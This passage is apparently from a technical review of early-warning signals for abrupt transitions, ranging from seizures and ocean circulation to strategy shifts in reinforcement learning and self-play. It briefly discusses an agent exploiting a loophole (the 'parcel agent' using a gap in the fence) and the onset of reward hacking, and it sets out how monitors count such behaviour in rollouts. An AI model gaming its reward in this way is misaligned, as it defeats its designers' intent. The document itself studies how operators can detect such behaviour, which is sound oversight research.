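Researchers had repeatedly reported slowing before epileptic seizures. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, tested the claim on 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of 28 patients, covering 105 seizures and about 1,650 sites. They computed variance and autocorrelation in windows of about 20 seconds. They then compared pre-seizure periods of several lengths, from half an hour to four hours, with the rest of the recording, excluding the hour after each seizure. As a control, they shuffled the intervals between seizures 19 times for each patient and required the real seizure times to score higher than every shuffled version.

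About one site in seven passed, and at most of those the indicators pointed to speeding up. Only two or three patients showed slowing in the autocorrelation, at 1–2% of their sites. Both indicators also followed a strong daily rhythm, which the researchers identified as a possible confounder. The result weakens the case for using these two indicators as general-purpose seizure alarms, but it does not rule out slowing in an unmeasured quantity or in a different kind of seizure.

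In climate science, the best-known dispute over these signals concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, relied on variance and autocorrelation, and acknowledged that about 150 years of indirect records only marginally meet the conditions for an early warning. Chen and Tung (2023), in *Evidence lacking for a pending collapse of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation*, reexamined an earlier warning by Boers and found that the rise in variance matched a rise in observational coverage. More observations made the record more variable, as extra rollouts would for a strategy share. Simulations do not settle the question either. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) reports that some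 climate models show no warning in the strength of the circulation before it collapses, and that variability falls in as many regions as it rises.

In *Learning from the past*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) examined 12 transitions documented in seabed sediments, ice cores and the tree-felling records of Pueblo societies. Variance rose before nine of them and autocorrelation before seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, nine or more rises would occur about 7% of the time, and seven or more about 39%.

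In the study closest to learning systems, *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out*, Saqr, López-Pernas and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.67 million attempts at math problems by 9,401 students on a digital practice platform. They computed six indicators from each student's scores over a growing window, and counted a warning when an indicator was at least two standard deviations from its running average at two successive points. By this rule, 88.2% of the students had a warning before they stopped practicing. With autocorrelation as the only indicator, the figure was 51.7%.

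Every student in the sample dropped out, so the 88.2% hit rate has no false-alarm rate to compare it with. Students who kept practicing might trigger the same rule just as often, particularly since each of the six indicators had many chances to trigger it. Two of the six are the same measurement, since the study defines the return rate as one minus the autocorrelation. The researchers interpret the lateness of the warnings, 77.7% of which fell in the second half of a student's record, as a sign of critical slowing down, but part of that lateness is probably built into the method. The window needs 50 problems and the average student solved 178, so a warning could hardly occur in the first quarter of a typical record, and only 0.1% of warnings did. Warnings were also slightly more common in the third quarter than in the last. Running the same rule on students who completed their practice would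 show how much of the result is specific to dropping out.

### Detectors trained on simulated transitions

Variance and correlation reduce a time series to two numbers, so a neural network might detect information that they miss. Bury and colleagues generated random pairs of equations, kept those with a bifurcation, and simulated each pair with noise, both with a parameter drifting toward the bifurcation and with it held fixed. They trained one network on 500,000 series of 500 points and another on 200,000 series of 1,500 points. Each learned to classify a series as approaching one of three kinds of bifurcation or none.

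The researchers then tested the detector on 268 series from systems outside the training set, including a heated tube that begins to hum, sediments and ice cores. It clearly beat variance and autocorrelation in six of eight comparisons. But they had picked the three real-world datasets because others had already reported slowing in them. For the sediments and ice cores, the series without a transition were simulations fitted to the early part of the record, so the false-alarm rate there is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in quiet periods of the real system.

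Later work showed how much such detectors depend on their training data. In *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on each of three simulated grid systems, two models of vegetation-like patterns and a standard model of a magnet, and tested them on all three. A detector scored close to 1, the maximum, on fresh data from the system it was trained on. On another system, the score sometimes stayed high and sometimes fell to about 0.5, the level expected from guessing. Swapping the training and test systems often changed the score sharply. One possible explanation, according to the researchers, is that the same warning pattern is stronger in some systems than in others, so a detector trained on strong examples misses weak ones.

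Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems*, compared the methods on 15 datasets. Their detector, TipPFN, can also use earlier episodes from the same system when assessing a new one. The table gives the AUC for distinguishing runs that approach a transition from runs that do not, averaged over several lead times.

| Test data | Rising variance | 2021 detector | TipPFN, no earlier episodes | TipPFN, two earlier episodes |
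|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated harvesting, fold bifurcation | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Simulated Atlantic circulation, condition changes too fast | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Seizure recordings | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Water flea populations | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

On the harvesting model, which fits the theory, plain variance does nearly as well as anything else. Where a condition changes too fast for the system to follow, variance and the 2021 detector score far below guessing. The averages are somewhat too high for every method, because the researchers chose each one's settings for the best overall score on these same datasets. The comparison may also understate the 2021 detector's performance. The detector needs at least 500 readings, but the test windows held at most 128, so the researchers had to stretch or pad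 them.

Most of TipPFN's lead comes from earlier episodes from the same system. Ma and colleagues got a similar result with a different method. They trained classifiers on thousands of randomized copies of the data around past transitions, and the classifiers beat both variance and autocorrelation in four of six tests on later transitions. Climate scientists have only a handful of past collapses to learn from, but a developer can rerun a training recipe with new seeds until enough runs have switched strategy and enough have not, if repeating the recipe takes little enough compute. A detector built this way would still need a fresh test whenever the recipe changed, since it could fail as Dylewsky and colleagues' detectors did on a new source.

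## Transitions that happen without slowing down

Critical slowing down warns of a transition only when a system's current state is losing stability, and many abrupt changes begin in other ways. In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) list seven types of abrupt transition and note that warning methods deal almost entirely with one of them, a bifurcation under small random noise. They call extending these methods to the other types perhaps the biggest current challenge in anticipating transitions.

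Four kinds of transition that happen without slowing down are relevant to an agent in training. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguished noise-induced and rate-induced transitions from those caused by a bifurcation. Later work added escape from a saddle. The fourth kind, the spread of a rare behavior after a chance discovery, is closely related to saddle escape.

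| Kind | What sets it off | What sign it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-induced jump | Chance pushes from one stable state into another | Sometimes flickering between the two |
| Rate-induced change | Conditions move faster than the system can follow | A growing lag |
| Saddle escape | A disturbance in the one unstable direction | Exponential departure, after the disturbance |
| Rare behavior, then reinforced | A chance discovery | Steady growth in the log-odds of its share, after the discovery |

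### Jumps caused by noise

A *noise-induced* transition is a jump between two states that both stay stable. Suppose two delivery robots keep meeting in a narrow corridor, and each can pass on the left or on the right. Either convention works, but mixing them causes collisions, so a pair that passes on the left returns to that convention after a small disturbance. A chance run of unusual training batches can still push the pair so far toward the right that further training completes the switch, even though the left-hand convention is just as stable as before. Physicists call a switch between two such states a first-order transition, and researchers also look for these transitions in network training.

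How long the old state lasts depends steeply on the noise. When the noise is weak and made up of many small pushes, the average time in a state grows, according to Hastings and colleagues, roughly as

exp(2ΔΦ / σ²)

where ΔΦ is the height of the barrier around the state and σ is the noise strength. If the exponent is 10, this comes to about 22,000. Doubling the noise variance halves the exponent and brings the figure down to about 150. Halving the batch size roughly doubles the variance of the noise in each training update. If the formula carries over to training, a switch that would almost never happen within one run could become routine after a change of that size.

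In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, the wait for an excursion of size L under noise of strength σ grows with exp(L²/σ²), while the duration of the excursion grows only with log(L/σ). Moving the edge of the stable region from 3σ to 4σ multiplies the wait by about 1,100 but lengthens the final excursion by only about a quarter. Variance and autocorrelation rise only during the excursion, which leaves little time to act on them. A state with a low barrier or strong noise will fail sooner on average, so an operator can at best estimate the hazard, not predict the step at which the transition will happen.

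Ecological models can change behavior abruptly without any warning signal. *Early warning signals* describes one by Hastings and Wysham in which a species spreads among eight patches of habitat. The populations switch by chance between wild oscillations and regular cycles while every parameter, including the amount of noise, stays fixed. In their second model, a food chain of three species across six patches, a small increase in environmental noise drives the top predator extinct. Neither the variance nor the skew of any population changes as the extinction approaches. Evidence from nature is less settled. Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no slowing before 25 abrupt climate changes of the last ice age and attributed them to chance, but a later analysis by Cimatoribus and colleagues reached a different conclusion.

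An occasional very large push can carry the system straight into the other state, so the wait before a transition no longer depends on the height of the barrier. A training run can receive such a push when a single batch produces an enormous update. Logging update sizes would record the event but give no advance warning, because the large update arrives together with the jump.

### Flickering between states

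If the barrier is low enough, a system may cross to the other state, return, and cross again before it settles. In *Echoes Before Collapse*, Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025) call this *flickering* and define it as noise-driven switching between coexisting stable states. In a training run, the model would use mostly strategy A in some stretches and mostly strategy B in others, so a histogram of the strategy share would have two peaks and the share's variance would be high. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe a lake whose sediments record swings between clear and turbid water years before the lake became permanently turbid.

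High variance alone does not identify flickering. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo and colleagues simulated six systems in two ways, 300 times each. In one version, a condition drifted toward the transition and the system flickered. In the other, the condition stayed fixed while the noise grew stronger and then weaker. Rolling variance rose in both, and in most of the systems it distinguished them about as well as chance (AUC about 0.5). A neural network they trained on simpler equations did far better on all six.

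Recognizing flickering is easier than forecasting the final switch, because a system under constant conditions can move back and forth between two states indefinitely. In real data, the network found flickering in a climate record from Ethiopia and in two of four records of dormouse body temperature before hibernation. It missed the flickering in the other two, which the researchers attribute to a spacing between temperature spikes that the training data lacked. All five records came from systems that did change state, so they cannot be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

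If the two robots flickered, they would use the right-hand convention for whole stretches of training before switching back to the left. The average return would dip only during the switches, because both conventions give the same return. To detect the flickering, an operator would have to log which convention the robots use.

### Changes too fast to follow

In a *rate-induced* transition, the stable state keeps existing and keeps its strength, but it moves, and the system cannot keep up. Ashwin and colleagues start with a simple case. If the state moves at speed r and the system returns toward it at rate k, the system trails behind by

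lag = r / k

With a recovery rate of k = 0.1 per step and a stable state that moves 0.02 per step, the system lags 0.2 behind that state. If the pull toward the state vanishes beyond a distance of 0.5, the system falls permanently behind once the state moves faster than 0.05 per step. The recovery rate stays at 0.1, so the variance and correlation of the fluctuations don't change as the speed approaches this limit.

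In most systems the pull weakens with distance, which lowers the limit. Ashwin and colleagues work this out for a fold whose stable state moves:

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, with λ increasing at speed r

At rest, the recovery rate is 2√μ and the edge is 2√μ away, so the simple model predicts a critical speed of 4μ, but the true value is μ. In a frame that moves with the state, the recovery rate is 2√(μ − r), where r is the speed. For μ = 1, it falls from 2 at rest to 1 at a speed of 0.75 and 0.2 at a speed of 0.99. Slower recovery can therefore warn of the transition if the speed rises gradually and the analyst first subtracts the steady drift. There is no such warning if the speed jumps from 0 to 1.2 in one step.

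This happens in training when a curriculum raises task difficulty faster than the agent learns. The agent could master every level given enough time, but it falls further behind until its behavior collapses. An engineer can measure the lag by copying a checkpoint and training the copy at a fixed difficulty until its performance levels off. If copies of later checkpoints gain more, the lag is growing. This method takes extra computing, and it does not measure how much lag the agent can tolerate before it collapses.

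Close to the critical speed, noise determines which runs tip. Huang, Bathiany and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for predicting rate-induced tipping*, simulated one such system 300,000 times with the same forcing and different noise, and about 37% of the runs tipped. They compared 60,000 runs that tipped with 60,000 that did not. Autocorrelation was indistinguishable between the groups, and variance rose in both. The spread of the values themselves differed, probably because runs that would tip had already drifted further from the stable state.

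Neural networks trained on these runs separated the two groups with 60% accuracy 100 steps before the change and 95% accuracy 10 steps before it, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other simulated systems gave similar results. But Huang and colleagues trained a separate network for each lead time, counting back from a change whose time they already knew, so an operator in the middle of a run would not know which network to use. The networks also had an advantage because the same equations produced their training and test runs.

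### Slowing that stays hidden

Sometimes the old state weakens but the usual indicators don't show it. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, simulated a predator that eats only adult prey, and raised the predator's death rate until the predator population collapsed at a fold. Recovery slows at every fold, but only in one direction, which in this model corresponds almost entirely to the number of juvenile prey. When random disturbances affected the juveniles, juvenile numbers fluctuated more before the collapse, but adult and predator numbers did not. When the disturbances affected the adults, or affected all three groups identically, none of the groups gave a warning, and their autocorrelation fell.

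The usual early-warning indicators work only if they track the right quantity and disturbances push the system in the direction in which its stability is weakening. In reinforcement learning, much of the randomness comes from the agent's own rollouts. If a strategy never appears in them, it creates no disturbance, and the indicators cannot show how the agent would respond to it.

Another model in *Early warning signals* is an exception to the rule that variance and autocorrelation should rise together. Its prey population fluctuates chaotically, and as predation approaches the level that wipes it out, autocorrelation rises while variance falls, so an alarm that requires both to rise would miss the collapse.

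### Escape from a saddle

A *saddle* is a state that is stable in most directions and unstable in at least one, like the low point of a mountain pass. A ball there rolls back if pushed toward a peak and rolls away if pushed toward a valley. In *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross argue that systems can stay near saddles long enough to look stable. Their example is a disease-free population. Most disturbances die away, but the arrival of a few infected people can start an epidemic, even though the conditions have not changed.

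They also argue that saddles are common in systems with many variables. If each direction were stable or unstable with equal probability, a resting state with ten directions would be a saddle 99.8% of the time. But training moves a policy away from many unstable states, so the figure is weak evidence of how often trained agents are at saddles.

Once a disturbance has a component in the unstable direction, that component grows exponentially, at a rate λ. The logarithm of the distance traveled then rises in a straight line with slope λ, and this is the warning sign. The time before the departure becomes visible is

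T = (1/λ) ln(visible size / initial size)

With λ = 0.1 per step, a disturbance of 0.0001 takes 85 steps to reach 0.5, and one of 0.00000001 takes 177. The warning sign cannot appear before the disturbance that starts the escape, so it can give at most 85 steps of notice in the first case and 177 in the second.

One of their tests uses a simulated network in which agents cooperate or defect with their neighbors, copy strategies that do well, and drop links in favor of more successful partners. When agents relink often, the network approaches full cooperation and stays near it until defection suddenly breaks out. The logarithmic distance changed direction before these outbreaks, but the researchers set no alarm threshold for this test. In a similar epidemic model, links between infected and healthy people gave an earlier sign than the number of infected people.

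Kuehn and colleagues set warning thresholds for measles records from 60 British cities between 1944 and 1966. They issued a warning when the fitted slope λ passed a given value, and counted it as correct if infections reached a tenth of the largest outbreak within the next five fortnightly readings. The predictions were better than guessing, but they describe them as far from ideal. Short time windows made the slope too noisy, and long ones were dominated by the preceding decline in cases.

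### A rare behavior, found by chance and then reinforced

An agent that always uses strategy A, in a task where B would earn more, is at a saddle. Small changes in how it carries out A die away, but a small increase in how often it uses B grows. Reinforcement learning is special in that it strengthens only behavior the agent has tried, so the agent cannot begin to leave the saddle until B turns up in a rollout.

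What happens next depends on the learning rule. In the replicator dynamics, a model of evolving populations that Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, use as their starting point, a strategy's share grows in proportion to the share itself and to the strategy's advantage over the average payoff. With only two strategies, B's advantage over the average is the payoff gap times the share of A. If p is the share of B, then

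dp/dt = a p(1 − p)

where a combines the payoff gap and the learning rate. Dividing both sides by p(1 − p) shows that the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by a per unit of time. On a plot of log-odds against training steps, B climbs in a straight line from the start. The parcel agent, whose odds of taking the gap doubled every 100 steps, followed this rule with a = 0.007.

Take a strategy that starts at one rollout in 10,000, with a = 0.1 per step:

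| Training step | Share of B | B in 1,000 rollouts | Average return, as part of its final rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.01% |
| 23 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 46 | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 63 | 5% | 50 | 5% |
| 92 | 50% | 500 | 50% |
| 122 | 95% | 950 | 95% |

A monitor that can detect B and checks 1,000 rollouts per step starts finding about one case per step at step 23, which gives about 70 steps of notice before B reaches half the rollouts. By step 63, about 30 steps before that point, the average return has risen by only 5% of the gap between the two strategies' returns. If the returns of single rollouts have a standard deviation as large as that gap, an average over 1,000 of them varies by about 3% of the gap by chance, so the rise is barely visible.

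False positives shorten the warning time. Suppose the monitor also marks 1% of ordinary rollouts as B. It then counts about 10 per step when B is absent, with a standard deviation of about 3. An alarm set three standard deviations above that level goes off when the true share of B reaches about 1%, near step 46. The warning time falls from 70 steps to 46, even though the monitor still catches every real case.

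#### Plain gradient ascent

Many agents choose between actions with a softmax function, which turns a score for each action into a probability. Plain gradient ascent moves each score in proportion to the action's advantage multiplied by its current probability, because an action that the agent seldom takes has little effect on the expected reward. Hennes and colleagues show that this extra factor carries through to the growth of the share. For two strategies, their equation reduces to

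dp/dt = c [p(1 − p)]²

where c is a constant. A strategy at 1% now grows about 25 times more slowly than the first rule would suggest, relative to its speed at the midpoint. The next table starts both rules at 1% and sets the constants (a = 0.1, c = 0.4) so that the two are equally fast when the strategies are level.

| Share of B | Step under the first rule | Step under softmax gradient ascent |
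|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 17 | 208 |
| 10% | 24 | 237 |
| 25% | 35 | 258 |
| 50% | 46 | 270 |

As B rises from 1% to 50%, it spends 36% of the time below 5% under the first rule and 77% under the second. The longer quiet period under the second rule makes the jump look sharper. The difference between the rules grows when B starts lower. From 0.01%, B reaches 50% in 92 steps under the first rule and in about 25,000 under the second.

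The long quiet period increases the warning from a monitor that counts B, measured from a share of 0.1%, from about 70 steps to about 2,500. But it can also mislead an operator who tries to forecast the switch. At a share of 1%, the log-odds in the second case are rising by only 0.004 per step. Extending them in a straight line puts the switch about 1,160 steps away, when it is 270 steps away. Under this rule, 1/p moves in a straight line while B is rare. It falls by about 0.4 per step from 100, which puts the switch about 250 steps away. An operator with enough counts can plot both the log-odds and 1/p and see which is straighter.

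Hennes and colleagues demonstrated the slow start in matching pennies. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the agent wins by matching. By the time the opponent switches, the softmax agent seldom plays tails, and it takes a long time to start playing it often again. Adding a third action that always loses made the agent's shortfall against the best fixed choice grow in proportion to the length of the game. The shortfall stayed constant for an algorithm that follows a discrete version of the first rule. These agents had two or three actions and no neural network. In larger systems, a single set of weights serves many situations and the optimizer rescales the updates, so neither rule will hold exactly.

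#### What selection looks like in a language model

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model whose strategy is visible in its output. The training data were answers by two invented characters, each of whom begins by giving their name. "Alice" correctly answers multiple-choice questions labeled A and refuses those labeled B, while "Bob" does the opposite. After this stage, the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning only to questions labeled A, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name given.

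Alice's share rose to nearly 100% in the five runs. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on the A questions and fell from 40% to zero on the B questions, which were the same questions under a different label. Reward on the training task would have shown only an improvement. Since both characters started with shares near one half, the experiment is evidence about how reinforcement selects between strategies, but it doesn't show how a model finds a new one.

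It also revealed a problem with measuring shares. Alice's share roughly doubled, but accuracy on the A questions rose by much less. The researchers traced the mismatch to their accuracy tests, which always took the model's most likely output and so exaggerated small initial imbalances between the characters. In preliminary tests that sampled outputs at random, accuracy did double, from 30% to 60%. A strategy with a 40% share in every situation would never appear in a test that takes the most likely output, because its rival would always supply that output. Monitors therefore have to count behavior in the rollouts sampled during training.

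For the softmax rule, Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that any strategy earning less than the best available reward eventually fades out. If two strategies tie for the best reward and a third does worse, the one that starts with the larger share increases its lead. So a rare newcomer that only matches the established strategy's reward falls further behind, whereas under the first rule the ratio between them would stay fixed.

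#### The date of discovery

This early warning depends on knowing which behavior to count. An operator who suspects that the parcel agent might use the gap in the fence can write a rule to detect that. If nobody has noticed the gap, the first sign may be a change in the average return, or the discovery that parcels are arriving by an unexpected route. A large-scale search for unfamiliar behavior avoids the need to guess, but it also flags many behaviors that will never spread.

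When the agent discovers B is still a matter of chance. Suppose that it stumbles on B once in a million rollouts, that each step uses 1,000 rollouts, and that the first success lifts B's share to 0.01%. Growth then follows the first rule. The discovery comes before step 105 in 10% of runs and after step 2,300 in another 10%. In both cases, the switch follows about 92 steps after the discovery, and a monitor gives about 70 steps of notice. The monitor's readings before the discovery are also the same, because B is absent.

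With more rollouts per step, the discovery takes fewer steps but the same expected number of rollouts, much as with the ramp defense in hide-and-seek.

B may also disappear after its first successes. At a share of 0.01%, it appears only about once in ten steps, and the updates from all the other rollouts can push it back down before it appears again. Kuehn and colleagues note the same effect in biology, where a small population that would grow on average can still die out by chance. A monitor that raises an alarm the first time B appears will therefore give some false alarms, even if it never misidentifies a rollout. One run can also lose the behavior while another with identical settings amplifies it, which helps explain why the onset of reward hacking varies between runs of the same recipe.

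## Strategy shifts in self-play

The parcel agent gets the same reward each time it goes through the gap in the fence. In self-play, a strategy's reward depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent is learning too. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, states that the other agents must keep their policies fixed for an agent to face an ordinary learning problem, in which the best policy does not change. When all the agents learn at once, the best policy changes as their policies do. One strategy can spread, make its counter-strategy effective and then give way to it, while the reward function, the learning rate and every other setting stay constant. The theory of critical slowing down assumes that some condition drifts, but these shifts can happen without any such drift.

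### Rock-paper-scissors

Let R, P and S be the probabilities with which an agent plays rock, paper and scissors against copies of itself. A win pays +1, a loss −1 and a tie nothing. Rock earns S − P on average, because it beats scissors and loses to paper. The average over the whole mix is zero, so under the replicator dynamics

dR/dt = R(S − P)
dP/dt = P(R − S)
dS/dt = S(P − R)

The three strategies' shares stay constant when each is one third. Under the equations, a mix near this point circles it at 1/√3 radians per time unit, completing a cycle every 2π√3 ≈ 10.9 time units. Each strategy has the largest share for about 3.6 time units per cycle.

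The growth rates of the three strategies add up to zero, so the product of their shares, R × P × S, never changes and the mix stays on one closed loop. In the monograph's simulation of 50,000 small steps from shares of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the product changed by only about 0.015%. A small push moves the mix to a neighboring loop, where it stays. The recovery rate is therefore always zero, which would keep an alarm for low recovery rates on constantly and never trigger one for falling rates.

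Other learning rules behave similarly. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that when players using a broad family of these rules face each other in zero-sum games, their mix of strategies keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started.

On a small loop the shares change smoothly and no strategy ever dominates. Loops near the edge look much more like behavioral transitions. On a loop where the product of the shares is one in a trillion, each strategy holds more than 90% for about 23 time units, and the handover to the next takes about 4.4. While rock dominates, the log-odds of paper rise linearly, like those of a newly discovered strategy, at about 1 per time unit. A monitor that can detect paper at a share of 0.1% therefore gives about 7 time units of notice.

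The average return stays at zero throughout. The monograph instead recommends tracking *exploitability*, which is how much a best response would win against the current policy. On the large loop, exploitability is close to 1 for nearly all of the period when rock dominates, and the best response is paper from the start. These measurements correctly identify the next strategy but give little indication of when it will take over. In a large game, finding the best response also means training a new agent against a frozen copy of the old one.

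A run can keep switching strategies even as it spends longer on each one, so longer spells do not show that training is settling down. *A trio of heteroclinic bifurcations arising from a model of spatially-extended Rock-Paper-Scissors* (2019) describes cycles in which each circuit takes longer than the last by a fixed factor. This factor is the rate at which a beaten strategy dies out divided by the rate at which the next one grows. If the first rate is twice the second, spells of 10 steps become 20, then 40, then 80. An operator may mistake the longest plateau so far for convergence just before the strategy switches again.

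Chance and finite step sizes also push the mix of strategies away from equilibrium. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that random fluctuations in a finite population make the closed loops of zero-sum rock-paper-scissors drift toward the edge of the strategy space. In the monograph's simulation of a related two-player game, both players moved in steps of size 0.1, and their distance from equilibrium grew from 1.4 to 3.8 in 200 steps. The variance of such a run rises about sevenfold with no change in any setting.

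### Lowering exploration

Exploration can stop the cycling. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, analyzed Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a value for each action and chooses actions with probabilities that depend on those values. A temperature T sets how random the choice is. Their equation adds one term to the replicator dynamics:

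dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(payoff of i − average payoff) − T (ln xᵢ − average of ln x)]

The new term raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones. Leonardos and colleagues proved that for any T above zero, learners in zero-sum games converge to a single mix of actions. In rock-paper-scissors that mix is the even split, and close to it the distance shrinks as e^(−Tt), so the recovery rate is T. Reducing T from 0.5 to 0.05 lengthens the recovery time from 2 to 20 time units, and at T = 0 the closed loops return. In this case, recovery does slow before persistent cycling begins.

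The autocorrelation can mislead here because the strategy mix still rotates as it recovers. When T falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the correlation between readings one time unit apart rises from 0.51 to 0.80, while the correlation between readings half a rotation apart falls from −0.07 to −0.76.

The choice of clock matters even more. One time unit in this equation equals T/α learning steps, where α is the learning rate, so a recovery time of 1/T units is 1/α steps at every temperature. With α = 0.01, that would be 100 steps whether T is 0.5 or 0.05, and a log of the run would show no slowing. Real learners also take finite steps, though, and near the even split each step multiplies the distance by

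√[(1 − α)² + α²/(3T²)]

if one population plays itself and updates the value of every action each time. This factor passes 1 near T = 0.041, and below that temperature the cycling grows instead of dying out.

| Temperature T | Recovery time in the equation's units | Recovery time in learning steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 120 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 300 |
| 0.042 | 24 | 2,000 |
| 0.040 | 25 | no recovery |

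The slowing is real, but it shows up late in a training log. If T falls by 0.01 every 1,000 steps, an alarm that waits for the recovery time to double goes off about 1,700 steps before the cycling starts. That interval is less than nine recovery times long, which is too short to estimate the recovery time well from ordinary fluctuations. Disturbing a copy of a checkpoint and measuring how long it takes to recover would work better.

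The warning is clearer in coordination games. If the two delivery robots in the corridor earn 1 for using the same convention and 0 for a collision, the same equation gives the even mix of left and right a recovery rate of T − 0.5. With α = 0.01, the recovery time is 200 steps at T = 1, 600 at T = 0.6 and 5,100 at T = 0.51. Below T = 0.5 the even mix is unstable, and the robots settle on one convention. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) found this pattern more generally, with three rest points below a critical temperature in some games and one above it. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Leonardos and Piliouras, 2020) adds that a tiny change in exploration can abruptly alter how many equilibria exist and which are stable. A team that lowers exploration on a schedule could look for slower recovery near such a point, if the learning rate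 and batch size stay fixed.

### Cooperation that does not last

A strategy that looks stable can also be transient from the start. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied two Q-learners that repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. After each round, an agent updates only the value of the action it just took. Earlier models, which assumed that agents update both values every round, predicted that the pair would settle at about 23% cooperation within a few hundred steps.

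One pair of simulated agents, which started out cooperating 90% and 70% of the time, appeared to settle on mutual cooperation. Cooperation broke down after about two million steps, and the pair eventually fell into oscillations that continued indefinitely. Another pair started near 50% and held a lopsided pattern, with one agent almost always defecting, for about 70,000 steps before the same oscillations began. Goll and colleagues reproduced these temporary patterns with a deterministic model that scales the update to each action's value by the probability of taking that action.

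Cooperation ends because defecting once is worth more than continuing to cooperate. With a discount factor of 0.8, the value of cooperating settles at 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 while both agents cooperate. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation would be worth 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17. But an agent's stored value for defection can be far below 17, and it changes only when the agent defects. Each defection closes 1% of the remaining distance to 17 and makes the next defection slightly more likely.

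Suppose the stored value of defection is 12 below that of cooperation, and the partner keeps cooperating. At T = 1, the model gives the following average course, which ends when the agent defects half the time.

| Gap between the two values | Chance of defecting per round | Steps left |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 in 163,000 | 1,260,000 |
| 11 | 1 in 60,000 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 200,000 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 34,000 |
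| 5 | 1 in 150 | 2,500 |

An alarm set to trigger when the gap reaches 10 would give about 200,000 steps of notice, compared with about 1,800 for one set to trigger when 1% of actions are defections. However, the early signal is sparse. The gap closes from 12 to 11 through about seven defections spread over about 760,000 steps, so in a real run the value would climb in a few isolated jumps.

Goll and colleagues advise examining all the values, not just the policy, because only a few may drift noticeably during a temporary phase. They did not test an alarm. A value can drift without causing a switch. If cooperating were worth 15 and defecting were really worth 6, the stored value of defecting would climb from 3 toward 6 and trip an alarm set to go off when the gap between the two values falls to 10, but the agent would still almost never defect. An operator can check whether a switch is coming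 by copying the agents, forcing one defection in the copy and measuring the return. A return near 17, against 15 for cooperating, means that cooperation will end if training continues.

Two related studies also connect exploration to the loss of cooperation. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed a game in which an agent can pay a cost c to give its partner a benefit b. Learners that take a random action with probability ε can settle into mostly cooperating if ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.5 when the benefit is four times the cost. Above that threshold, the cooperative state disappears. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) trained 900 agents on a grid with one shared neural network. Settings with more exploration ended with less cooperation and smaller gaps between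 the values of cooperating and defecting. They measured cooperation after training, so the results show that cooperation and the value gap change together across settings, but not which changes first within a run.

Agents can change strategy with little change in the cooperation rate. In another of Geng and colleagues' simulations, agents learned to choose among whole strategies for a repeated game. The population ended up cycling among three strategies: a generous one, one that always cooperates, and one that does the opposite of its partner's last move. Cooperation stayed close to 100% throughout, and the average payoff hardly changed.

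### A test on collapsing cooperation

Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, tested warning signals on a simulated network of 100 agents that either cooperated with their neighbors or cheated. At each step, a newcomer copied the strategy of a successful agent and linked to each of that agent's neighbors with probability q, while a randomly chosen agent left. They raised q from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.02. At each value, they let an all-cooperator network settle for 1,000 steps, added one cheater and waited until the cheaters either died out or took over. They repeated this 20,000 times for each value of q.

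Cooperation survived almost every invasion over a wide range of q and then collapsed over a narrow one. Before the chance of survival fell below one half, the largest number of cheaters reached in an invasion rose, and cheaters took longer to die out, which lowered the return rate (one divided by the number of steps to recovery). The average number of links per agent was the most consistent indicator across strengths of selection, but when selection was weak it was accurate only close to the collapse. All the indicators worked better when selection was strong.

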